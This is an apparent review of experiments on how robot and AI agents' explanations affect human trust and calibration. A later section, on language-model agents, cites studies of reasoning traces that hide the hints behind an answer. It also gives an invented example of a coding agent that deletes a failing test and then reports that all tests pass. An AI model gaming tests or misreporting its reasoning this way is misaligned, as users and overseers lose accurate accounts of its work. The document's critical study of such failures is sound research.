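Another way to shorten an explanation is to answer "why this instead of that?" and leave out anything irrelevant to the difference. Winikoff measured how much this shortens explanations, using the algorithm that reduced the coffee agent's six reasons to two. He generated 1,000 random trees of goals and actions, each with at least 20 nodes and up to five levels. For every action in a tree, he compared the number of factors in the full explanation with the number in a contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

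The contrastive explanations were shorter than the full ones, and the difference was greatest when the full ones were longest. Once full explanations had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees that other researchers had designed for controlling lifts and planning deliveries.

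Winikoff then tested whether people benefit from the shorter versions. He randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. After excluding those who failed attention checks or answered the trust questions inconsistently, he analysed the answers of 104 people. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, they saw the full and contrastive versions for each scenario and said which they preferred.

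| What the agent did | Reasons in the full version | Contrastive version, reworded | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | All the ingredients were at home. | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | 3 | I had no mixer. | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | I had a spatula. | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | 4 | I was not at the charging station. | Full |
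| Gave supplies to a rescuer | 7 | I was with the rescuer and holding supplies that I had not yet delivered. | No significant preference |
| Flew towards the supply depot | 7 | I had no supplies and was not at the depot. | No significant preference |

The full explanations had at most seven reasons, so the experiment did not test the long explanations that contrast would shorten most. Ratings of the explanations' quality, and of whether their level of detail was right, did not differ significantly between people assigned full explanations and people assigned contrastive ones.

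Participants trusted the agents more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). Elsewhere, the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but the contrastive medians are higher either way. With no explanation, the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, neither significantly different from those for contrastive or full explanations.

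Some of the extra trust in the drone may have come from removing an error rather than from shortening the explanation. The full explanations in the last two scenarios cited the wrong task for the drone, and the contrastive versions left this mistake out.

Winikoff also asked participants whether the agent had done what it should. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident of this than people who had read none (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). He suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. Length alone does not explain the results well, because the full explanations in these two scenarios gave four reasons each, and those that gave seven reasons had no such effect.

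Participants' prior knowledge may matter more. The scenario descriptions had already told them that the first side of the pancake was done, or that the drone's battery was low. Readers without an explanation could assume the agent had acted for that obvious reason. The full explanations repeated the reason and added statements that readers might question. The drone, for example, said it had received no new requests, although it had already accepted a request to guide a rescuer and was now flying to a charger. This account is untested. The effect itself also needs confirming, because a strict correction for testing six scenarios would require a p-value below about 0.008.

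### When the contrast answers the wrong question

The spatula and charging scenarios are also the two in which people preferred the full explanation. For the spatula, Winikoff suspects the problem was the foil, the alternative that the contrastive explanation assumed readers had in mind, since they may not have been thinking of tossing the pancake. A reader who instead wondered why the robot didn't let it cook longer needed to know that the first side was ready, which the contrastive explanation left out. It also didn't mention tossing, so readers couldn't tell what the contrast was.

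The same account fits the drone. The software used charging the battery as the foil, which the drone could not do yet because it was not at the charging station. Someone who sees a drone fly away from its mission is more likely to ask why it is not guiding the rescuer. The contrastive explanation left out the reason, which is that the drone's battery is low.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested foils more directly in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), although with an AI adviser rather than an agent that acts. In an experiment with 628 people, the adviser recommended exercises. For some participants, it explained how its choice differed from the choice predicted by a model of human decisions. These participants improved their own decision-making skills more than participants who read ordinary explanations, and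 their decisions with the adviser's help were no less accurate.

A third group got contrasts with a randomly chosen foil. They learned less than people who got the predicted foil, but the difference was only marginally significant, so it gives the mismatched-foil account a little support. Because the researchers used one model to predict everyone's choice, many of the "predicted" foils were probably wrong for the person reading them, which would have made the two groups more alike.

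Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves, which takes effort but means the system doesn't have to guess it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, another group made their own choice first, and the adviser then compared its recommendation with that choice. They learned about as much as people who got the predicted foil, but felt less competent and less in control. A user who asks a robot "why didn't you go to the dock?" has already named the foil, with no extra effort.

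### Explaining only the decisions that matter

An agent can shorten its explanation of a long route by skipping the steps where its choice made no difference. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) tested this in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* with a robot that moves across a grid. They call a square critical if the robot's best and worst moves there lead to sufficiently different results.

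In one of their examples, the robot can move east or south. It moves as intended 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. The expected distance to the destination is 6.67 squares from its present position, 5.56 from the square to the east and 10.00 from the square to the south. The expected distances after each move are

- east: 0.9 × 5.56 + 0.1 × 6.67 ≈ 5.67
- south: 0.9 × 10.00 + 0.1 × 6.67 ≈ 9.67

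The difference is 4 squares, so this choice is worth explaining. The robot can say that east leads to the shortest route. It can also say that east leaves it more flexible, with four options instead of two at later critical squares.

One hundred online workers looked at three maps and rated seven kinds of explanation, including no explanation, on how well they understood each one and how much they trusted it to be correct. Adding "because it leads to the shortest route" to a statement of a single move raised both ratings. Adding a reason about flexibility improved understanding but had little effect on trust.

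Skipping squares saved reading time but lowered understanding. When people chose between whole-route descriptions that gave no reasons, 58% preferred the one that listed every move and 26% the one that listed only critical moves. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer list seemed better supported, even though the extra moves were unimportant. The shorter description stated that all other decisions led to equivalent routes but gave no evidence for this.

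The longest explanation combined all three features, covering only the critical squares and giving both kinds of reason where they applied. People trusted it more than a plain list of moves but less than a single move explained as leading to the shortest route. The researchers attribute the smaller gain in trust mainly to the squares it left out, not to the number of reasons.

That is plausible, but the comparison can't show whether it is true, because the explanation with all the features described a whole route, whereas those with a single reason described one move. A statement about one move is easier to check and believe. A fairer test would give both kinds of reason for every square on the route, then remove the unimportant squares and see whether trust falls.

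### What the reader knows and has time for

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies of contrastive and selective explanations have produced inconsistent findings. Differences in users' prior knowledge probably account for some of the inconsistency. An expert on underwater vehicles already knows that a "GPS fix" improves the survey data, so the detailed version only repeats this. The music listeners had no such knowledge and needed the chart to see how the recommender worked. But no experiment has given experts and newcomers the same explanations at several levels of detail, and the two studies also differed in their tasks and measures.

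Workload also matters. In *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues showed students a simulation of delivery drones that reported events such as damaged packages. Eight students saw every message, and eight saw only those the drones had marked as important. In the last scene, which had ten drones and 16 packages, students who saw every message were more likely to agree that there was too much detail (median 3.5 against 2.5 on a five-point scale, p = 0.044). But they also tended to feel surer that one viewing was enough to understand the simulation (4 against 3, p = 0.058). People can therefore find an explanation excessive and still feel better informed by it.

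In a later study, *A Human-Agent Architecture for Explanation Formulation*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues found that people understood drones better with contrastive explanations and a filter that adapted to the situation than with a fixed filter. The researchers could not confirm a similar effect on trust.

Speaking more often also adds to the load. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged guide robot lead 12 people along a hallway while a language model described what was happening in phrases of at most eight words. One version mentioned only obstacles and another added the planned route, both speaking every three seconds. A third described obstacles and the route every two seconds and drew on a longer record of what the camera had seen.

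Participants were more satisfied with explanations of obstacles and the route every three seconds (3.74 out of 5) than every two seconds (3.26). The three-second explanations also scored higher than explanations of obstacles alone (3.30), but that difference was not significant after correction. Ten participants were sighted and wore eye masks, and some found the faster updates overwhelming. The two blind or visually impaired participants did not report this, and one wanted more detail, such as the size of each obstacle. Young and colleagues suggest that frequent updates help blind and visually impaired users keep their bearings in an unfamiliar place. Two people are too few to establish that, but their answers are a reason not to rely on sighted volunteers when deciding how much detail to give.

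People probably wanted the full explanation for the spatula but not for the mixer because the missing reason mattered only for the spatula. Neither knowledge nor workload explains the difference. "I had no mixer" leaves out only that the robot wanted to make pancakes, which everybody knew, while "I had a spatula" leaves out why the pancake needed flipping. Likewise, the underwater assistant's second guess seemed unnecessary until it became the most likely one. An agent should therefore be more reluctant to leave out a reason when it is unsure of its main one, or when that reason would change what the user does. For example, if the inspection robot reports only its low charge and not the van blocking its route, the operator may send out a fresh battery and leave the van there.

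Designers can avoid some of these choices by giving details in steps. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people read about the data behind a property recommender and then wrote critiques of it. They saw a summary or a detailed account, either all at once or in steps. People who got the detailed account in steps wrote the best critiques, and their workload was similar to that of people who read summaries. Showing the detailed account all at once did not consistently produce better critiques than a summary. But people found summaries the most comfortable to read.

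The result may not carry over to an operator's work, because only about eight people used each version and no robot was waiting for a decision. Details given in stages also help only if people look at them. In the music study, people who had a chart of the whole process could look at it at any time during the session, but they did so about once on average. Half of those who looked at it correctly described how the software chose artists.

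## Which styles raise trust, and is that trust deserved?

People trusted Robb and colleagues' inspection robot most when it gave both context and history, and they trusted Winikoff's agents more when the agents gave contrastive explanations rather than full ones. Neither experiment tested whether people trusted more reliable agents more, and a style that raises trust in every agent, reliable or not, can do harm.

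In an invented example, an operator supervises two robots that each report on 100 pipes. One reports correctly on 90 pipes and the other on 50. She either accepts a report or checks the pipe herself, and she can't tell which of a robot's reports are wrong without checking.

| Effect of the explanations | Reports accepted from the reliable robot | Reports accepted from the unreliable robot | Wrong reports accepted |
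|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 | 60 | 6 + 30 = 36 |
| Raise trust in both robots | 90 | 90 | 9 + 45 = 54 |
| Make trust follow reliability | 90 | 20 | 9 + 10 = 19 |

An experiment with only the reliable robot could not distinguish the last two rows, because acceptance rises from 60 to 90 in both. When both robots are included, users accept the most mistakes with the style that simply raises trust and the fewest with the style that calibrates it, even though the calibrating style's average acceptance is lower than with no explanations.

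### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a robot to open medicine bottles, including some with safety caps. Two parts of its software helped choose each action. A planner had learned which sequences of actions usually open a bottle, and a touch model predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

The averages come from Edmonds and colleagues, who randomly assigned 150 people to five groups. Everyone watched the robot open a bottle once and fail once, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted its ability to open one. They then watched a new video without explanations and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

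| Explanation shown with the first two videos | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| The plan, updated at each step | 81.9 | 64% |
| The forces on the gripper | 75.7 | 54% |
| The plan and the forces | 82.6 | 64% |
| A text summary at the end | 70.1 | 59% |

People trusted the robot more when they saw either of the two displays that included its plan than when they saw the text or no explanation. Showing the forces alone made no significant difference to trust. The text summary, which described why the robot had succeeded or failed, helped people predict the robot's behavior (p = 0.036) but did not make them trust it more. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, but the two should be kept separate, since someone can correctly predict that a robot will fail without trusting it.

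The results for prediction are stronger than those for trust. Five groups make ten possible pairs, so a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005. Both plan displays still outperform no explanation on prediction at that threshold (p = 0.002 and 0.004), but none of the differences in trust meet it (p = 0.019 to 0.030).

Edmonds and colleagues also conclude that the explanation people trust most need not come from the component that contributes most to performance. The touch model did better than the planner on a cap that the robot had to pinch, yet showing people the forces did little for their trust. This is a sensible warning to designers, because a technician investigating a failure on that cap would probably need the forces, even if customers preferred to see the plan. But the evidence for this conclusion is weak. Across all the bottles, neither component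 performed significantly better, and people who saw the plan did not trust the robot significantly more than people who saw the forces.

All five groups watched the same robot, so differences in its performance can't explain the extra 11 points of trust. The increase might have corrected undue scepticism or created undue confidence. The researchers could have tested this by also showing people a weaker version, since the robot opened fewer bottles when it used only one component. If people who saw the weaker version's plan trusted it just as much, the display would be raising trust without helping them judge how well the robot works.

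### Robots that cite their rules

A robot can also justify an action by the rules it follows. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a shopping robot with two rules, to bring home everything its user wanted and not to steal. The user wanted glasses and a watch, but the robot could afford only one. It bought the glasses and left without stealing the watch, because the rule against stealing took priority.

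The researchers showed 89 people written conversations in which a user questioned the robot. There were three versions:

- **Reasons in plain English:** the robot said that taking both items would have broken a more important rule, and explained on request that it would have left with glasses it had not bought.
- **The same reasons in clumsy English:** the robot gave its rules almost as its software stored them, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".
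- **A bare statement:** the robot said that the alternative would have broken more important rules, and gave no details.

People who read the plain version felt they understood the robot's message and its decision-making better than the other two groups did. They also had more trust in its ability to "obey norms in a principled way" than people who read the clumsy version (p = 0.004). The difference in trust between them and people who read the bare statement was not quite significant (p = 0.060).

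The robot behaved identically in all three versions, and the first two gave the same reasons, so the significant gain in trust came from better English. People may reasonably take clear language as a sign of competence, but it doesn't reliably show whether a robot will steal.

In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) tested whether trust depends on which rule a robot claims to follow. A humanlike robot called Ray said that it followed one of five rules: do whatever helps itself, helps others, is logical, is good or is normal. It then described seven morally ambiguous things it had done, such as cheating at trivia to draw level with a cheating opponent. The researchers showed 410 people videos of Ray, and another 76 met it in person.

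The stated rule had no significant effect on trust in either experiment, whether the researchers measured it with a questionnaire, by how close people were willing to be to Ray, or by asking whether they trusted it. About 60% said they did. People apparently trusted a robot that said "I do whatever helps myself" no less than one that promised to help others.

One reason may be that many participants missed or forgot the rule. Right after the video, 66% of viewers correctly identified the rule Ray had stated, and only 51% of those who met Ray did so at the end of their session. Ray also never used the rule to explain a particular act, whereas Kasenberg and colleagues' robot applied its rules to the decision in question. Every group heard a rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether stating one is better than stating none.

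People may have been sensible to ignore Ray's stated rule. Ray told the same stories whatever rule it claimed to follow, so people who judged it by its actions would have trusted it equally in every group. A test of whether people's trust is calibrated would include some robots that follow their stated rule and others that break it.

### What the robot is doing, why, and what comes next

Explanations are only one way to make a robot easier to understand. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, distinguish between explainability (why the robot is doing something), legibility (what it is doing) and predictability (what it will do next). They showed 322 people pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. Each person saw one of eight versions, in which each of the three qualities was either high or low.

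Explainability and legibility raised both trust in the robot's competence (performance trust) and trust in qualities such as its honesty (moral trust). Predictability raised only performance trust, which makes sense because a robot can be predictably dishonest. The researchers found no significant interactions, and so no sign that an explanation mattered more when the robot's behaviour was hard to read.

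Explanations also made people feel that they could predict the robot. High explainability accounted for about 12% of the variation in how predictable people found it, after allowing for the other factors, while cues about its next move accounted for only 7%. The feeling may have been partly justified, because knowing that a robot needs to charge helps someone guess where it is going. But participants never had to make a prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could predict the robot better or only felt that they could.

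In a second experiment, 901 people watched a video of a robot that was either high or low in all three qualities. Participants placed more performance trust (0.73 standard deviations) and more moral trust (0.38) in the more transparent robot. They answered in English, German or Italian, and the difference in performance trust between the Italian and German groups was even larger (0.96), which could be due to culture or translation. Because different groups can give the same robot very different scores, researchers can't tell from a questionnaire score alone whether people trust a robot too much or too little. They have to compare trust in robots that deserve different amounts of it.

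### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, varied both a robot's reliability and its explanations. Online participants searched a simulated town with a robot scout that declared each of eight buildings safe or dangerous. They could enter with or without protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

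Half of the six versions of the robot were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally called a dangerous building safe. Each participant completed three missions with one version, which gave one of three kinds of message:

- **No explanation:** the robot stated only its verdict.
- **Confidence:** it added, for example, that it was 78% confident.
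- **Sensor readings:** it added what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

The software generated these explanations from the beliefs and observations behind each verdict. When the microphone detected a threat but the faulty camera did not, the robot's stated confidence fell. The table gives the results for the 140 people in the analysis.

| Robot and explanation | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Verdicts followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
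|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, none | 4.31 | 74% | 72% | 52% |
| Faulty, confidence | 6.15 | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Faulty, sensor readings | 6.07 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| Perfect, none | 6.39 | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Perfect, confidence | 6.18 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| Perfect, sensor readings | 6.57 | 93% | 93% | 92% |

Explanations made the trust ratings a worse guide to reliability. Without explanations, people rated their trust in the perfect robot 2.08 points higher than their trust in the faulty one. The gap shrank to 0.50 when the explanations gave sensor readings and to 0.03 when they gave confidence levels. The explanations did not significantly change any measure for the perfect robot, so the gap closed because people trusted the faulty robot more.

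But their decisions improved a great deal. The faulty robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time, so always following it would have meant being right 83% of the time. People without explanations were right less often than that (72%) and people with explanations more often (92% and 87%), so those with explanations must have been better at telling which verdicts to reject.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how selective they were. A correct decision means either following a right verdict or rejecting a wrong one, so

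right verdicts followed = (verdicts followed + correct decisions − 16.7%) / 2

Without explanations, people followed a right verdict in (74.2 + 71.9 − 16.7) / 2 = 64.7% of all decisions. The robot was right in 83.3% of cases, so people followed about 78% of its right verdicts. They followed a wrong verdict in another 9.5% of decisions (74.2 − 64.7), or about 57% of its wrong verdicts.

| Faulty robot's explanation | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed |
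|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 34% |

These estimates assume the same error rate in every group, which may not hold exactly because some teams had to restart more often. But people followed more of the right verdicts and fewer of the wrong ones, as they should if their trust is calibrated from one decision to the next. The overall share of verdicts followed is a poor measure because these two changes offset each other, leaving it without a significant change.

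Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more when it gave explanations because the explanations made it more useful. A scout that reports its uncertainty is a better teammate than one that doesn't, even if its verdicts are no more accurate. People who got explanations also completed nearly all their missions, and may have given the robot some of the credit. Their trust ratings would still mislead a commander who used them to decide whether the robot could work without a person checking its verdicts.

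The explanations also raised people's self-rated understanding of the faulty robot, from 3.66 out of 7 to 5.51 with confidence levels and 5.71 with sensor readings. But confidence levels don't explain how the robot works, and only the sensor readings could have helped someone trace the fault to the camera. Wang and colleagues did not test whether participants had identified the fault.

The experiment suggests that an explanation calibrates trust only if it differs between the agent's good and bad decisions. Wang and colleagues contrast their explanations with one from an earlier study, which people received before working with an automated system. That explanation raised trust, but it served more or less as an excuse for later mistakes because it did not help people tell which advice was wrong. Similarly, a goal such as "I want to keep you safe" would be equally true whether the scout's verdict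 was right or wrong.

### Which experiments can show calibration

To show that trust is calibrated, an experiment must vary reliability, either by comparing better and worse agents or by having one agent make both good and bad decisions, and must record what people do in each case. Wang and colleagues varied reliability, but their published averages allow only an estimate of what people did in each case. Buçinca and colleagues, and Rismani and colleagues, checked whether people accepted an AI adviser's mistakes.

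Edmonds and colleagues, Kasenberg and colleagues, Banks and Koban, and Angelopoulos and colleagues varied the explanation or presentation but not the robot's reliability, so their experiments can show that a style raises trust but not whether the increase is deserved. Adding participants would make the estimates more precise but would not solve this problem.

Measuring trust only once, or only by questionnaire, can also mislead. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise a robot while doing a second task, and measured trust by the participants' behaviour. The explanation's effect faded over repeated trials, and participants' behaviour revealed changes in trust that did not appear in their survey answers. A single rating after a short video could therefore overstate an effect that would soon disappear in use.

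### When explanations reduce compliance

Kaptein measured behaviour over months of real use and found that children with diabetes were less likely to follow a robot's suggestions when it explained them. The tablet showed a list of four activities, and a virtual robot recommended the first. On some log-ins the robot also explained its choice by naming a learning goal, in either neutral or emotional wording ("It would make me happy if you learn…"). The children followed 23% of the unexplained suggestions, 7% of those with neutral explanations and 11% of those with emotional ones.

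The evidence is fragile because the comparison covers only 15 of the 48 children. The three conditions differed significantly overall (p = 0.037), but neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation after correction for multiple tests. Kaptein found a clear difference only in an additional test that combined the two kinds (9% with explanations, 23% without, p = 0.011).

If the effect is real, the explanations may have reduced children's trust in the robot. Its software picked one goal at random from those an activity served, and a single video could serve goals as different as recognising low blood sugar and eating more vegetables. A child given an irrelevant goal as the reason might conclude that the robot did not know what they needed.

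Explanations may instead have improved the children's judgement. A child who already knew how to recognise low blood sugar could skip a quiz on it and choose something more useful. In that case, following fewer suggestions would be a success, as it was for participants who rejected the faulty scout's wrong verdicts.

A lasting loss of trust in the robot is a less likely explanation because the explanation condition changed at each log-in. Children who had stopped trusting the robot should have ignored its unexplained suggestions too. They might still have lost faith in a particular suggestion after hearing a poor reason for it. Kaptein also considers the possibility that children skipped the longer messages and picked at random. Random picking alone would select the first of four activities 25% of the time, not 9%. To reach 9%, children would also have had to close the list without choosing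 anything nearly two thirds of the time.

Kaptein did not measure trust or record why children turned suggestions down, so we can't tell from the study which reading is right. A repeat could first test which skills each child had mastered, then check whether explanations mainly led children to skip activities they no longer needed. If so, the explanations had improved their judgement. If children skipped activities they still needed just as often, the explanations were putting them off useful practice.

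## What changes when the agent is a language model that writes its own explanations?

Most of the robots described so far gave explanations that a person had written or that software had assembled from the robots' plans. An agent built on a language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text, can write its own explanations. If a user asks about its goal, its beliefs, its history or why it chose one action over another, it can give a fluent answer whether or not that answer matches what produced the action.

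These agents also work for longer. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that work on their own for hours or days. Few users will watch every step, so most will rely on what the model writes about its work. The table gives invented examples from a coding agent asked to fix a program that fails one of its tests.

| What the user reads | When the model writes it | Example |
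|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before it acts | I will find the error in the date code, fix it and run the tests. |
| Reasoning trace | Before each answer or action | The failure seems to come from the date code. Perhaps the time zone is missing. |
| Summary | During or after the work, from the trace | I traced the failure to the date code. |
| After-the-fact report | When it has finished | I dealt with the failure, and all the tests now pass. |

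The agent could write all of this after deleting the failing test instead of repairing the program. The last line would still be true, because the remaining tests pass.

### How often stated reasoning omits the real cause

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. The trace can influence the answer, because each new word depends on the words before it. But the trace need not describe the calculations the neural network uses to choose those words. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces that made no sense to a reader. It adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the traces themselves, so the summary can omit a cause that the trace includes.

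When an agent's explanation is read off a goal-plan tree, a developer can check it against the tree. A language model has no such tree, so researchers add something to the prompt that is likely to influence the answer and see whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

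In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models on prompts that had no planted bias. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This kind of contradiction occurred in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1.

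DeepSeek R1 omitted the real cause of its answer 61% of the time in one study and rationalised less than 1% of the time in the other. These results are compatible because the first study counted only answers that a hint had changed, while the second counted only open contradictions on ordinary questions. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent misreports its reasons in everyday work, and newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

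### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Palod and colleagues tested how such text affects readers. They recruited 125 high school graduates who knew some science and mathematics, but not enough to solve problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

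The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either DeepSeek R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by another model, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. The table's fourth column is the second minus the third. It would be 100 for someone who judged perfectly and about 0 for someone who guessed.

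| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Ratings that the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 | 64% |
| Case for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 | 83% |
| Case for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 72% |

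In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read traces told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read arguments for and against the answer. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than these results support. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only presenting both sides helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

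Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The group with no explanation had the highest rate, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% for the other groups. The researchers attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups came from the same population.

The group shown traces and the group shown two-sided cases differed mainly in how readily they accepted an answer. The first accepted 65% of all answers and the second 57%. The two-sided case would therefore be the better choice if accepting a mistake does serious harm, and the trace would be better if rejecting good work does.

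Even that advice goes beyond the evidence. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly

1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. The largest difference in the column for wrong answers is 11 points, so chance could account for all of it. The true margin is probably wider, because the same person made several of the judgments.

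The helpfulness ratings differ more. DeepSeek V3 wrote an argument for each of DeepSeek R1's answers after seeing only the question and the answer. Yet people most often rated this text as helping them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the lowest ratings to the trace, the only text that DeepSeek R1 wrote while working out its answer. These ratings evidently measured how clear an argument was rather than how much it revealed about the process.

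Confusing traces may have warned people that an answer was wrong. When people found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 87% and 56% when they found it helpful. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. If confusing traces did serve as a warning, a model that tidies traces into summaries could remove it. But people may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

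An argument that an answer is wrong is useful only if it contains real evidence. Palod and colleagues include one such argument about an integral that DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly. It lists mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but doesn't show that the model made any of them. A model could write similar warnings about almost any answer.

The experiment tested question answering, not long tasks. An exam answer is right or wrong as a whole, but hours of coding can produce nine sound changes and one bad one. Participants could not check the answers, while the coding agent's user can open the test file. She may also have to judge the work after the agent has done something she cannot undo.

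### Why feeling informed is not evidence of accuracy

An explanation that raises trust by making people feel that they understand may seem to have earned that trust. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, studied the connection between this feeling and trust with 128 people and seven charts about predictive models. One chart, a heatmap of a circuit board, marked where the model had detected a possible defect. Everyone rated each chart twice, once on its own and once with an explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

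With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to divide the gain in trust into a part that went along with the gain in perceived understanding and a remainder:

- gain in perceived understanding × extra trust per point of understanding: 0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239
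- remaining gain in trust: 0.016
- total gain in trust: 0.255

Perceived understanding therefore accounts for about 94% of the gain in trust, and the remainder is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

None of these numbers depends on whether anyone understood the models. Suppose a model rejected a circuit board because of a shadow in the photograph, but the written explanation is that a connector was loose. A reader who finds this explanation clear will raise both ratings, and the analysis will give the same result as if the explanation were true. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an "illusion" of understanding, and recommend comprehension checks and tests of whether people detect errors.

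The analysis also can't show that perceived understanding caused the trust. The researchers varied the text, not people's understanding, and each person rated both understanding and trust for the same chart. Someone could have given higher scores on both just because they liked the writing. The text about the circuit board also mentioned that heatmaps had increased inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how the model works. Yet the circuit board chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points.

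The experiment didn't compare users' trust in correct predictions with their trust in incorrect ones, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. It also used charts about predictive models, not an agent's account of its own work.

### Conversation about a plan

A language model can phrase explanations while another program supplies the reasons. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), the reasons came from a planner, a program that searches for sequences of actions that achieve a set of goals. The language model only translated the user's questions for the planner and put the planner's answers into ordinary English.

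In their small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but the match and the cooking clash. The planner looks for minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that cannot all be met unless any one of them is dropped. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the planner identifies the match as the goal to give up. The language model can then reply that the parent would need to cancel it.

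The researchers compared this system with fixed templates in a harder version with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. Each goal was worth points, and 131 people had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination. One group typed questions or clicked on suggestions from the language model. The other group chose from a fixed list of questions and read template answers from the same planner.

| Measure | Conversation | Templates |
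|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People with the highest possible score | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

People rated the conversational explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier, but their plans were not significantly better. The difference in scores has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit but probably not a large one.

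The conversation group asked half as many questions as the template group but did not get less information. One question, such as whether the plan had room for any other goals, could send the planner many queries, and the average user's questions produced about 42 queries. People who asked more questions in conversation also tended to score higher (r = 0.33), which was not true of the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that conversational explanations build on one another better. But participants chose how many questions to ask, so those who worked harder may have both asked more and scored higher.

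This arrangement makes the reasons more reliable because the planner computes the conflicts, but users may still misread them. The researchers checked 100 questions and found that the language model had identified both the type and the subject correctly in 91. They did not measure whether it reported the planner's answers accurately. Accurate reporting is difficult when the model condenses many conflicts into a few sentences, and it could turn a true reason into a false one in the process.

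### What users believe about agents and want to know

Studies of what users believe about these agents have relied on small groups with more technical experience than most people. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) discusses a study by Brachman, Kunde and colleagues of what users know, and want to know, about a chatbot that can act for them. All 24 participants in that study worked in the technology industry. Petridis and colleagues studied 16 professionals who were early adopters of AI, and a third study recruited 20 computer science students.

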